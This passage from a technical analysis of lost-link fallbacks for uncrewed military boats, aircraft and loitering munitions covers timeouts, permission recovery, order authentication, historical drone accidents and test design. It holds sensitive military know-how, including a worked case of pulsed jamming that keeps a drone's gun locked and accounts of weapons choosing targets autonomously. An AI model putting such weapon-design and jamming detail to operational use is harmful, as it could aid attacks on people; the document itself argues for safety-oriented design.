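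Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026), in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*, found 364 outages in 131.7 hours on one ship and 44 in 83.5 hours on another. Most lasted about a second or less, but some came in clusters. While the first ship lay in Dubrovnik beside a bridge that probably blocked part of the sky, its terminal logged about six seconds of consecutive outages under three different causes. Counted separately, these would have looked like three harmless interruptions, but together they were long enough to trigger a five-second timeout. A cruise ship is also a steadier platform for an antenna than a small drone boat, so the patrol boat's connection is likely to be worse.

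A terminal that has dropped off the network completely takes longer to reconnect. In ground tests near Munich, Baltaci, Meer and colleagues found that their drone's satellite link needed a few minutes to reconnect, while its two other radio links needed seconds (*Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, 2026). On such a link, a 60-second timeout would expire every time the terminal had to reconnect.

Very long gaps also occur on networks that otherwise look healthy. Wang and colleagues sent heartbeats every 10 milliseconds between computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. In one day-long recording, 99.9 percent arrived within 67 milliseconds of the one before, but one gap lasted 219.7 seconds. The burst model above would practically never produce a gap that long. Giving detectors two seconds to raise the alarm, instead of 0.2, cut the lowest false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, but no detector was best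 in every setting. The long gap added only one false alarm but accounted for most of the time the detectors were wrong. A reviewer should therefore check how long the software is wrong as well as how often.

Some of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested calculate a level of suspicion that rises as the silence lengthens, instead of giving a yes or no. Each function of the machine can then have its own threshold. The patrol boat, for example, could lock its gun after five seconds and wait several minutes before it gives up its patrol. On the bursty link in the table, however, the gun would lock 590 times in ten hours, or about once a minute, and the operator would have to select the target again each time. On a link like the one Fang and colleagues measured, it would lock about once a day, which a crew could tolerate.

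### The loss of a Global Hawk

On the morning of 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone then under development, crashed on the test range at Edwards Air Force Base in California about 20 minutes into a flight, even though nothing had been wrong with the aircraft. Nobody on the ground was hurt, according to *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*, an Air Force release (Baker, 1999).

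It carried a flight termination system, a receiver that lets safety officers bring down an aircraft that is out of control. Norris, who covered the accident for Flight International, reported that three radio tones controlled the system. The first was a continuous monitor tone, which worked much like a heartbeat. If it stopped, the aircraft would return and land by itself. The second tone armed the termination system. The third kept the armed system from acting, so once the second tone had arrived, losing the third was enough to destroy the aircraft.

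That morning another team was testing a termination transmitter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 kilometres away, to prepare for later Global Hawk flights. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* reported that the drone was at 41,000 feet over the neighbouring China Lake range. By the radio-horizon rule given earlier, an aircraft at that height can receive signals from a ground transmitter about 460 kilometres away, compared with only 130 kilometres for an aircraft at 1,000 metres. According to Norris, the Nellis signal arrived just as the aircraft banked, and the turn briefly cut off the signal that was keeping the termination system from activating.

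Thompson reported in Time magazine that the crew of the accompanying F-16 saw the drone roll onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dive into the desert. It had shut down its engine, set its flaps for a spiral and erased its classified data. The erasure comes from Thompson's account of the investigation; Norris does not mention it. Erasing the data makes sense as a precaution against capture, but if the same signal also brings down the machine, a false trigger destroys evidence that could explain why it happened.

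The accounts disagree about the missing tone. The Associated Press (1999) reported the accident board's finding that the aircraft had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest. Flight International later wrote that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. Both can be right only if the "signal from Edwards" was some other transmission, or if the holding tone came from another site, such as China Lake. Most importantly, NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that a healthy vehicle received arm and destruct commands from a range uninvolved in its flight.

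An Air Force spokesman told the Associated Press that no one was to blame. That seems too lenient, because the rules required managers to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area. Edwards and Nellis were in different areas, although a drone flying at 41,000 feet is within range of both. The receiver also could not distinguish one station from another. The loss was among the events that led the Air Force and NASA to develop an encrypted termination system, which had gone through about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure by March 2011, according to *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011).

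A fallback trigger can therefore cause the loss of the machine, as also happened in a much smaller accident. *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, a post on the PX4 forum, describes a 7.5-kilogram aircraft that was flying its mission normally until it lost its data link and switched to circling, as instructed. The autopilot cut the throttle to zero, and the heavy aircraft stalled in the turn and crashed. Its builder planned to disable the trigger. This is only one user's account.

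Anyone approving a fallback should therefore ask what happens if it starts when nothing is wrong. If the patrol boat locks its gun by mistake, the operator loses a few seconds. Silence alone should never be enough to make the boat scuttle itself, because a false alarm would then destroy it.

### Getting permissions back

When a heartbeat reaches the patrol boat at 06:00, the software must determine whether contact has really returned. For years PX4 had a setting for how long a link had to stay healthy before the software cleared the loss. The default was zero seconds and the maximum was three, and PX4 (2019) then removed the setting from the published list. With the default, the loss could clear as soon as the link looked healthy, which is convenient for aerial filming but a poor way to restore a weapon's permission to fire.

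In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, imagines a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation. Its software correctly reduces its permissions. The munition then gets one good position fix and briefly regains contact with its operator. If the software restores permissions by the same test that removed them, that single reading could be enough to let the munition attack again. Oktenli recommends that software reduce permissions immediately but restore them deliberately.

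The proposed rule has four parts. First, designers list what must be true before the software may carry out each class of action. On the patrol boat, steering might need only a reliable position, while firing would need a working link, a target selected by the operator and an unbroken radar track. Second, a permission ends at once when a mandatory condition fails, and it returns only after good evidence has persisted for a while, an independent source has confirmed it, the operator has given a fresh command, or some combination of these. Third, a restored permission is tied to the evidence behind it. If the operator authorises fire on one radar contact and the radar then loses it, the authorisation lapses and does not pass to the next contact. Fourth, testers attack the recovery step, for example with pulses of jamming, and plot the machine's permissions over time to see whether any come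 back too early.

Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different one from a munition that loiters near civilians. That is sensible, but it means each programme must set its own waiting time, which is the hardest number to choose.

Slow recovery also prevents what Oktenli calls permission flapping. If the boat's gun locked whenever link quality fell below 50 percent and unlocked whenever it rose above that, the gun would lock and unlock repeatedly while the link hovered around 50. Hysteresis, a stricter threshold for regaining a state than for losing it, prevents this. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

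The stricter threshold, for treating contact as restored, has to suit the link. Suppose a designer locks the gun after ten missed heartbeats and requires 60 in a row to restore contact. If the link loses 20 percent of its messages independently, a short calculation shows that a run of 60 would take about 38 days on average at one heartbeat per second. Requiring 40 of the last 60 would work much better, because such a link delivers 48 of 60 on average.

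Other systems use or propose variants of this idea. An aircraft running ArduPilot automatically resumes what it was doing after a brief loss of radio signal, but after a longer loss it stays in its fallback until someone changes the mode. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for automated retail systems, cuts the software's authority at once and restores it one level at a time. As a side effect, permissions depend on past events as well as current readings, as *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) notes of its own rule for software agents. Two boats with identical readings at 06:05 may have different permissions, and an investigator will need their histories to see why.

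There is little direct evidence for Oktenli's version. In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, Oktenli (2026) tested a related design in 250 runs of a browser-based simulation, with scenarios that included false satellite-navigation signals and loss of radio. The software changed its authority level in about 150 milliseconds of simulated time, but no aircraft flew. The case for slow recovery rests mostly on reasoning and on long experience with hysteresis in other machines, which is probably enough to support the basic principle but not any particular waiting time.

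### Late orders and false senders

An enemy can also fake the recovery and so influence when the machine regains its permissions. The enemy can pause the jamming for a few seconds or send false navigation signals that agree with one another. A waiting period filters out brief returns of the signal, but gives little protection against an enemy who can keep up the pretence for as long as the rule requires. The software therefore needs to check who sent the signal and when, as well as how good it looks.

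Timing matters because networks store messages and deliver them later. In the flight tests by Baltaci and colleagues, the drone always had at least one working link, but its data reached the ground in bursts, some of it already too old to use. The transport software held back newer packets until the missing older ones arrived, then released them all together. *AQUILA* (2025) measured no packet loss over a mobile-phone network on test flights up to 500 metres, but it did measure large jumps in delay. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) found that during laboratory attacks on a drone's 5G control link, commands could go missing or arrive too late while the drone and ground station stayed connected.

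The danger for the patrol boat is a stale order. Suppose the operator selects a target at 19:59:58 and the network holds the message until 06:00. The order is genuine and comes from an authorised person, but it is ten hours old, and the boat may then aim at whatever is now in that position. Each order should therefore carry its time of issue, an expiry time and a serial number, so that the software can discard anything expired or repeated. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough for this, since a drift of 20 parts per million adds up to less than a second over ten hours. The boat should not correct its clock using satellite signals that an enemy may have faked.

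The boat must also authenticate whoever resumes command. It cannot rely on counting heartbeats, because an enemy can record and replay them. Commonly, the boat sends a random number that it has never used before. The shore station combines the number with a secret key that both sides have held since before launch, and sends back the result. The boat does the same calculation and compares the two results. A recording of an earlier reply will not match, because it was calculated from a different number.

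This proves that the sender has the key, but not that the right person is at the console. The watch commander who signed the directive may have gone off duty at midnight, or an enemy may have captured the station with its key inside. The directive should name who may take over and in what order, and each of these people should have a personal credential that others can revoke. A boat that was out of contact when a credential was revoked must receive the revocation before any other order.

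Transferring control can be risky even between two legitimate controllers. In November 2001 the US military accidentally destroyed a working test missile about 55 seconds into its flight from Kodiak, Alaska, while trying to transfer control of its flight termination receiver from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft. According to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001), the missile was on course and within every safety limit until it was destroyed.

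Orders that only restrict the machine should not all be exempt from checks. A late or false "lock the gun" does little harm, but "terminate the flight" also takes permissions away, and obeying it destroys the aircraft, as happened with the Global Hawk. Orders to destroy, scuttle or erase need checks at least as strict as those for orders to fire.

### If the enemy simply keeps jamming

The commanders' objection that an enemy will jam any weapon that jamming disarms applies here too. Oktenli anticipates it, and replies that letting a machine keep full authority when its evidence is degraded does not defeat jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Oktenli argues that it is better to set a useful minimum of permitted actions, a "degraded-mode floor", before the mission. The machine should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it may lose permission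 to attack but still navigate, watch, track a target, relay data or go to a designated area.

This reply is convincing for the patrol boat, whose main job is to watch, because jamming its satellite link does not blind its radar or cameras. It is less convincing for a loitering munition, which is built to strike. If the munition can only circle and go home, the enemy has protected the target. Oktenli allows that it might still attack some classes of target when several independent onboard sensors agree. But software would then be selecting targets without an operator, which makes the weapon autonomous under American policy, and civilians' safety would depend on how well the software recognises objects.

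A narrower exception, for a target a person chose minutes earlier, would answer most of the objection. Losing the radio link does not make the camera image worse, so if the weapon has kept track of the target, as with Ukrainian target lock, the evidence for the attack still holds. Oktenli's own principle allows this, unless the designers made a working link a condition for finishing the attack.

Slow recovery stops an enemy from choosing when the boat's gun is live, but it also makes the gun much easier to keep locked, a problem Oktenli's reply does not address. Suppose ten seconds of jamming lock the gun, and the software then needs 60 seconds of clean signal to unlock it. An enemy who jams for ten seconds in every 70 can keep the gun locked indefinitely while transmitting only 14 percent of the time. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming takes fewer resources than continuous jamming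 and is harder to locate.

The specimen directive avoids most of this because it has no waiting period for the gun. Only a fresh command unlocks it. When a gap in the jamming opens, an authenticated operator can look at the current picture and give that command, and 60 seconds is long enough to do both. But if each jamming pulse forces the satellite terminal to spend minutes reconnecting from scratch, the gap closes before the operator can see anything. The gun then stays locked, and a commander who needs it to fire has to find another link or send a crewed ship.

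## Choosing what the machine does during the silence

Locking the patrol boat's gun settles what it may shoot at between 20:00 and 06:00, but someone must also choose before launch where the boat will go. It can wait in place, return, continue its task, go to a safe area or stop. An aircraft can also land, and some machines can destroy themselves. A weapon can finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen, or select a new target. A good choice endangers few people, leaves little to explain afterwards and still makes sense if the situation has changed since the commander signed the orders.

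### Waiting, returning or carrying on

Waiting in place suits short gaps. Most measured Starlink outages end within seconds, and if the machine has stayed put, there is nothing to undo and little to explain when the link returns. Its crew also knows where to look for it. But waiting does not help if a jammer covers the whole area, and an enemy who caused the silence may know where the machine is. A boat that waits in a shipping lane endangers other crews, and so does an aircraft that circles at a height others use. Waiting also burns fuel that the machine may need to get home.

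Returning home recovers the machine and its recordings. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes this as the typical procedure for drones, because the crew can reconnect near the base over a direct radio link. It puts people along the route and at the base at risk, because an enemy can follow a drone home. Home may also have moved. If a ship launches an uncrewed boat and sails on at 15 knots, after ten hours it could be 150 nautical miles from the launch point, and a boat returning there would not find it. If every machine turns back when its timeout expires, an enemy can clear an area of drones by jamming for a minute or two.

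Carrying on with the task makes sense when a person has already fixed the details. An aircraft with orders to photograph six bridges along a set route can do so without deciding much. If the commander ordered radio silence, carrying on is the only fallback that doesn't defeat the purpose. The risk is that the task may no longer be a good idea, for example because a rescue operation has started in the area. Carrying on also leaves much more to explain than waiting, because some tasks leave many decisions to the software. If the order is "Find out what that trawler is doing", the software has to decide how close to go and how long to stay, and the trawler's crew may later want to know why an armed boat followed them for an hour.

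A safe area is often a good compromise. The machine moves away from traffic and the suspected jammer to a place that its crew can search. But the area may no longer be safe if, for example, a fishing fleet has moved in since somebody chose it. One outage can also affect many machines at once, as one did in the US Navy's test off California. If two dozen boats share a meeting point, the fallback sends them towards each other, so each boat needs its own position and arrival time.

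### Stopping, landing and self-destruction

A machine that stops, unlike one that waits, shuts down its propulsion. At sea this is usually tolerable, because a boat floats without power and does little damage at drifting speed. However, a current of 1 knot would carry the patrol boat 10 nautical miles in ten hours, the full width of its patrol area. It could drift into a neighbour's waters or onto rocks, and someone may tow it away.

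A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs down. A fixed-wing aircraft needs air moving over its wings to stay up, so the closest it can come to stopping is to fly in circles.

Underwater vehicles are normally out of contact, so a missed heartbeat is a poor trigger for the fallback. It is more practical to schedule contacts, such as surfacing at midnight to call by satellite, and to start the fallback when the vehicle misses one. Designers usually make these vehicles slightly buoyant, so one that stops its motor rises slowly to the surface. That makes recovery easier, but the vehicle may come up under a ship or reveal a secret mission, and under ice it cannot surface at all. A vehicle that settles on the seabed instead endangers almost nobody, but its owner may never find it or learn what it did.

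Landing brings an aircraft down under some control, but it endangers anyone at the landing place and, in enemy territory, gives the aircraft to the enemy. Self-destruction is meant to prevent captures like that of the secret RQ-170 stealth drone, which the United States lost in 2011 and Iran later put on display. Fern and colleagues cite that loss among cases in which a drone did not follow its lost-link procedure as its crew expected. But an explosive charge can kill bystanders, such as a curious fishing crew who might be tying up alongside a silent boat when the timer runs out. The explosion may also destroy the only record of what the boat had done. Stopping, locking the gun and erasing secret keys would be a better choice for the patrol boat, whose commander has already accepted that it may be lost.

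### What aviation authorities and controllers want

The most detailed official requirements cover aircraft. NATO's *STANAG 4671* is an airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones weighing 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. Its first edition requires the manufacturer to establish a strategy for when the data link is lost, get it approved and set it out in the flight manual, but does not prescribe a single fallback. The strategy must include an automatic attempt to reconnect within a "short reasonable time", and the crew must get a visible and audible alert.

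In the accompanying guidance, NATO gives three examples of what an aircraft might do in such an emergency. It can fly a pre-programmed course to a site where nobody is likely to die, fly a course meant to regain the link, or circle a set point. The aircraft should store its fallback route in its own memory and may reconnect to any available control station. Meanwhile, the control station should predict the aircraft's position from the mission plan, its progress before the link was lost and the fallback strategy, and show the prediction to the crew.

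Whether the operator can make that prediction is a good test of any fallback. If the patrol boat follows a fixed track, its operator can mark a likely position for 02:00 on the chart and warn other ships, but if the boat chooses which vessels to follow, the operator can mark only a large circle.

The standard also treats harm to people as worse than the loss of the aircraft. It classes a forced landing that may destroy the aircraft but is unlikely to kill anyone as "hazardous", and an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone as "catastrophic". A designer should therefore accept losing the aircraft on empty ground rather than risk flying it home across a town.

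The NATO standard does not cover weapon release, deliberate interference with the data link, avoidance of other aircraft, or any flight whose course or actions the crew cannot predict. A loitering munition that meets the standard may fly soundly, but meeting it is no evidence that the munition will attack the right target. NATO has since issued new editions, so anyone certifying an aircraft should use the current one.

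Air traffic controllers have to deal with whatever a drone does after it loses contact. Fern and colleagues, in a study involving NASA's Ames Research Center, report that lost-link procedures vary substantially with the aircraft and the mission. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed to these procedures case by case. Incident reports described drones that left their assigned altitude or turned without warning after losing contact.

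The team tested several procedures in a simulation with 12 retired controllers, all of whom had worked in the busy Southern California airspace it reproduced. Each controller handled ten runs with a single drone among the other traffic. In some runs nothing went wrong. In others the drone lost its link and either turned for home after one or eight minutes, or kept its course and changed altitude by 1,000 feet. Some runs involved emergency landings after a loss of oil pressure.

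None of the procedures had a measurable effect on safety, efficiency or workload. Aircraft came too close to one another an average of 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after a minute and 0.46 times when it made an emergency landing, but chance could explain the difference. The controllers most preferred the drone to keep its course, followed by turning back after eight minutes, turning back after one minute and, last, making an emergency landing.

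This is weak evidence that lost links are harmless. The controllers were used to slow and unusual aircraft, and the researchers never ran the same traffic without a drone. The drone's pilot also called the controller each time to explain, which a real crew might not do as promptly. The controllers' preferences are more useful evidence. They preferred the eight-minute turn, which gave them more time, to the one-minute turn, although the manoeuvre was the same. An aircraft in shared airspace should therefore hold its course for a few minutes before it turns, unless something dangerous lies ahead.

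### Finishing an attack or choosing a new target

Finishing an attack is the easiest use of force to justify, because a person has already chosen the target. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Skynode S, a low-cost target-lock device from the American company Auterion. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, compares it to a "fire and forget" missile. Drones using it hit their targets every time in tests. But a hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the marked object, not whether the attack was still acceptable when it got there.

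This fallback needs a short time limit because it endangers people who arrive between the operator's last look and the impact. Afterwards, investigators must establish whether the drone struck the object the operator marked. The operator's last picture helps, but the impact usually destroys the drone's memory.

Letting the weapon select a new target is militarily attractive because jamming the link then does not protect anything the weapon can recognise. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian news site. Because a radar transmits, it is easier to distinguish from civilian objects than a truck is. A weapon that identifies targets by camera puts everyone whose vehicle resembles a target at risk. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects new targets while out of contact is autonomous.

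Letting the machine choose its target also leaves the most to explain. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia but hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Investigators can learn from wreckage what software a drone carried, but it is much harder to learn why the drone headed for that petrol station or whether a person had picked the station beforehand.

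### The rule of 1907

The oldest legal model for a weapon that nobody controls is a naval treaty, Hague Convention VIII of 1907. It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed their mark.

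The convention's text covers only contact mines and torpedoes, and only if every country in the war is a party, so it does not apply to a loitering munition or the patrol boat's gun. Its principle is still useful, though. A weapon that has lost its controller or its target should become harmless unless somebody has a good reason for it to stay dangerous. The convention also makes this a requirement for how the weapon is built, so an inspector can check a mine before anyone lays it. The equivalent on the patrol boat is the gun lock.

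The torpedo rule carries over best. It forbids a torpedo that misses one ship from threatening another, and by the same logic a munition that loses track of its target truck should not search for a different one.

The convention's one-hour allowance for drifting mines does not transfer well to faster weapons. In a current of 1 knot, a mine drifts 1.85 kilometres in an hour. A munition searching for targets at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 67 seconds, and after an hour it could be anywhere within a circle with about 2,900 times the area of the mine's. A rule modelled on the convention would therefore have to limit the area a weapon can reach as well as the time allowed.

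The drafters were much less strict about anchored mines that stay in place. Countries need only "do their utmost" to make these harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipping of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. Countries that did not yet own suitable mines only had to convert their stock as soon as possible. These exceptions show how easily a duty to make weapons harmless can become only a duty to try. The warning to shipping is still worth copying: unless a patrol is secret, a navy could announce that an uncrewed boat is patrolling a rectangle of sea and may not answer calls.

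### The Swedish trial

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. According to Internetua, people had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but never intervened. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also relied on a human-drawn map. The map presumably set the area it could attack in.

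The link stayed up throughout, so the trial demonstrated that the drone could choose a target unaided, but not how it would behave after a real loss of contact. The developer's account, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), gives a different impression, opening with a drone that has no network connection and no operator involved. It names a different aircraft from the one in the press account, and its list of target types includes missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles but no engineering vehicle. Both accounts probably describe the same demonstration, since the company's home page, Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, uses the same drone name as the press account. Perhaps the engineering vehicle was standing in for one of the listed types. These basic facts are unclear even though the demonstration was planned and people were watching.

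One could say that the drone was only continuing its task and decided no more than a homing missile does. People chose the area, the types of target and how to rank them, and the software applied their instructions.

That argument is too broad, because if the task is "attack the most valuable vehicle in this area", any choice the drone makes inside the area counts as continuing it. A better test is whether a person had picked out the particular object before the drone attacked it. In Sweden nobody had, as far as the published accounts show. The software made a new choice when it compared several objects and selected one. The human-drawn area limited where a mistake could happen, which is excellent protection on a closed test range, where the organisers can keep everyone else out, but would be much weaker around a real road, where anyone driving past would also be inside the area.

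The same software could cross this line during a mission that began with a human choosing a target. Scaleout explains that the drone can react without its operator if a higher-priority target comes into view. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit when it detects the target again. The company reports that its position estimates were accurate to within 1 or 2 metres. But a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 330 metres in 30 seconds, and a similar vehicle may by then be closer to that position. The drone may therefore set out after the operator's target and strike a different vehicle, with no obvious point at which anyone decided to switch targets.

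A fallback for such a drone should forbid it to switch targets and should cancel the attack if the drone loses track of its target. With its attack function locked, the drone could still be a useful scout during the silence. Scaleout describes searching and attacking as separate functions, so that a drone can look for vehicles, store what it finds and share the list when a radio link becomes available.

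### Three machines and their second decisions

The machine can keep to its first choice only while its fuel or battery lasts. The latest it can leave for the recovery place, counted from the moment the link fails, is its remaining endurance minus the journey time and a reserve. The table applies this calculation to the patrol boat, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft and the loitering munition sent against a radar truck. The distances and endurance figures are invented.

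| | Patrol boat | Unarmed reconnaissance aircraft | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the link fails | 20:00, with fuel for 18 hours at 8 knots | 20:00, with fuel for 9 hours at 110 knots, 220 nautical miles from base | 20:10, with battery for 30 minutes at 100 km/h |
| First action | Lock the gun and keep patrolling inside the rectangle on a fixed track | Hold course and altitude until 20:08, then fly home by an agreed route and circle near the base | Finish the attack on the chosen truck until 20:15, if it has never lost track of it. Otherwise lock the warhead and circle |
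| Forbidden throughout | Following a vessel out of the area, or firing | Leaving the agreed route, except to avoid a collision | Attacking anything else |
| Fuel or battery limit | 7 hours to a recovery point 56 nautical miles away, plus 2 in reserve: leave by 05:00 | Arrive by about 22:16 and keep 1 hour in reserve: stop circling at 04:00 | 6 minutes to an empty disposal area 10 km away, plus 4 in reserve: leave by 20:30 |
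| Second action | Go to the recovery point outside the harbour and wait for a crewed boat | Land automatically at the base, or come down at a chosen unpopulated site | Disarm for good and come down in the disposal area |
| Who is most at risk | Fishing crews in the area and on the way back | Other aircraft, and people near the landing site | People near the truck, and anyone who later finds the munition |
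| Main thing to explain | What it approached, and where the gun pointed | Why it turned, and whether it kept to the route | Whether it struck the chosen truck, or why it broke off |

The boat gets the longest patrol because it can lock its gun and still do most of its job. The aircraft goes home sooner because it shares the sky with other people, but engineers then have almost six hours to repair the link while it is near the base. If they fail, airfield staff already know that the aircraft will land at 04:00 and can clear the runway. The munition gets only five minutes to finish its attack, and it never gets permission to search for another target. If the link returns before 20:30, an operator can look at the current picture and authorise a new attack.

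The specimen directive contains a mistake. It lets the boat patrol for 12 hours without contact, until 08:00, but on this night the boat must leave at 05:00 to keep its fuel reserve. A commander who read only the 12-hour limit would expect the boat to stay three hours longer than it can. The software should act on whichever limit comes first, and the commander should see both before signing the directive.

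The commander also cannot fix the departure time entirely in advance. If a 1-knot current slows the boat to 7 knots over the ground on the way back, the journey takes 8 hours and the boat should leave at 04:00. Software can recalculate the departure time from the remaining fuel and the boat's actual progress, but the commander should approve the formula and the reserve. If the boat has no usable position, it cannot reliably reach the recovery point, and stopping with its lights on is probably the safest choice left.

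If the boat leaves the far end of its area at 05:00, it will have covered 8 nautical miles when the link returns at 06:00 and will still be inside the rectangle. The operator will see an armed boat heading for the coast without having ordered it to. Low fuel, a faulty compass or someone else's commands could explain this, and the operator needs to know which it is before deciding whether to turn the boat around.

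## Testing whether the fallback can be relied on

The patrol boat is meant to lock its gun soon after 20:00 and leave for its recovery point at 05:00. Before signing the orders, the commander needs evidence that it will. Earlier accidents are a good guide to what that evidence must cover, because a simple test would have missed some of the faults that caused them.

### A helicopter that did not turn back

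On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact. The software should have brought the helicopter back to base, but it flew 20 nautical miles (about 23 miles) in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that they had been out of contact for about 20 minutes and that the helicopter had come within about 40 miles of the capital.

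The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* gives a more specific explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software then abandoned the routine. If so, testers who only switched off the transmitter could have seen the helicopter turn for home every time and never found the fault. The helicopter's transponder did alert air traffic controllers to the loss of contact, as intended.

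The Navy restricted the helicopter's flights, changed the software and pointed out that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. A spokesman said nothing similar had happened before. This record gives limited reassurance, because the lost-link routine is tested only when the link is lost, which may have happened very few times in those hours.

### Boats that stopped, started and collided

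In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California when more than a dozen of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Shelby Holliday and colleagues, excerpted in two critical blogs, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* and *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025).

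The boats ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril replied that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said the boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, complained that the newspaper had presented an autonomous boat's stop after a faulty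 command as damaging, when the boat had behaved correctly.

Luckey has a point, because these boats did what their designers intended when they could not accept their inputs, whereas the Fire Scout's fallback failed. But stopping, though reasonable for one boat in open water, is a poor fallback for a dozen boats in the middle of an exercise. A boat tested alone would have passed, yet stopping created a hazard when the boats were together. The remedy is therefore to choose a better fallback as well as to fix whatever made the boats reject their inputs.

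The next accident happened on 23 June 2025, while support vessels were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. One of the drones accelerated past its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Another crew rescued the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

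Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains how one command had such a large effect. An operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the safety lock that kept the drone out of autonomy mode. In that mode, the software steered to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object. Because the drone was roped to the towboat, it sped up, slowed down and swerved in front of it, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control. After the captain fell into the water, the drone turned back towards the towboat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear.

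L3Harris, which made this boat's autonomy software, said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed platforms. After the accident, the drones got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The 80-metre rule is also a warning for the patrol boat, because the specimen directive requires it to stay 500 metres from other vessels and later to wait for a crewed boat to collect it. Without an exception to the distance rule, it may move away from the crewed boat.

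In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* judged from the video that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair and the other was built by BlackSea Technologies. Both makers declined to comment to Reuters. A person with direct knowledge attributed the June and July accidents to software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

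The three accidents of 2025 are relevant to fallback testing, even though no published account attributes them to a lost radio link. Stopping is a common fallback, and a stopped boat is safe only if everything else nearby avoids it. Anyone testing a fallback should therefore also test how other machines respond to it.

### What the tests must cover

A tester should cut the patrol boat's link under varied conditions and check that the gun locks each time. A single test on a calm afternoon in the middle of the patrol area would leave out most of the conditions in which the fallback might fail. The table lists four things to vary and the settings to try for each.

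| What varies | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Mission phase | Under tow; on the way out; on patrol; with a target selected; on the way back |
| Kind of loss | Uplink only; downlink only; both; on and off every few seconds |
| Satellite navigation | Good; jammed; giving a false position |
| Return of the link | Steady; in short bursts; with a ten-hour-old order arriving first |

The correct response to a lost link depends on the mission phase. If the boat is under tow, its engine must stay off. If a target has been selected, the gun must lock and the selection must lapse, even if the operator gave the order to fire a second before the link failed. If the boat is on its way back, it should keep going, because restarting its patrol could use up the fuel it needs to get home.

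Partial loss is easy to neglect. To imitate a failed downlink, the tester should block the boat's transmissions but not its reception, and check that the gun still locks. For intermittent loss, testers need to replay recordings of real gaps, including the clusters that occur near bridges and during reconnection, because switching the link off and on by hand is too mild a test. They should also try real radio noise on a range where they may legally transmit it, because a jammed receiver behaves differently from an unplugged one.

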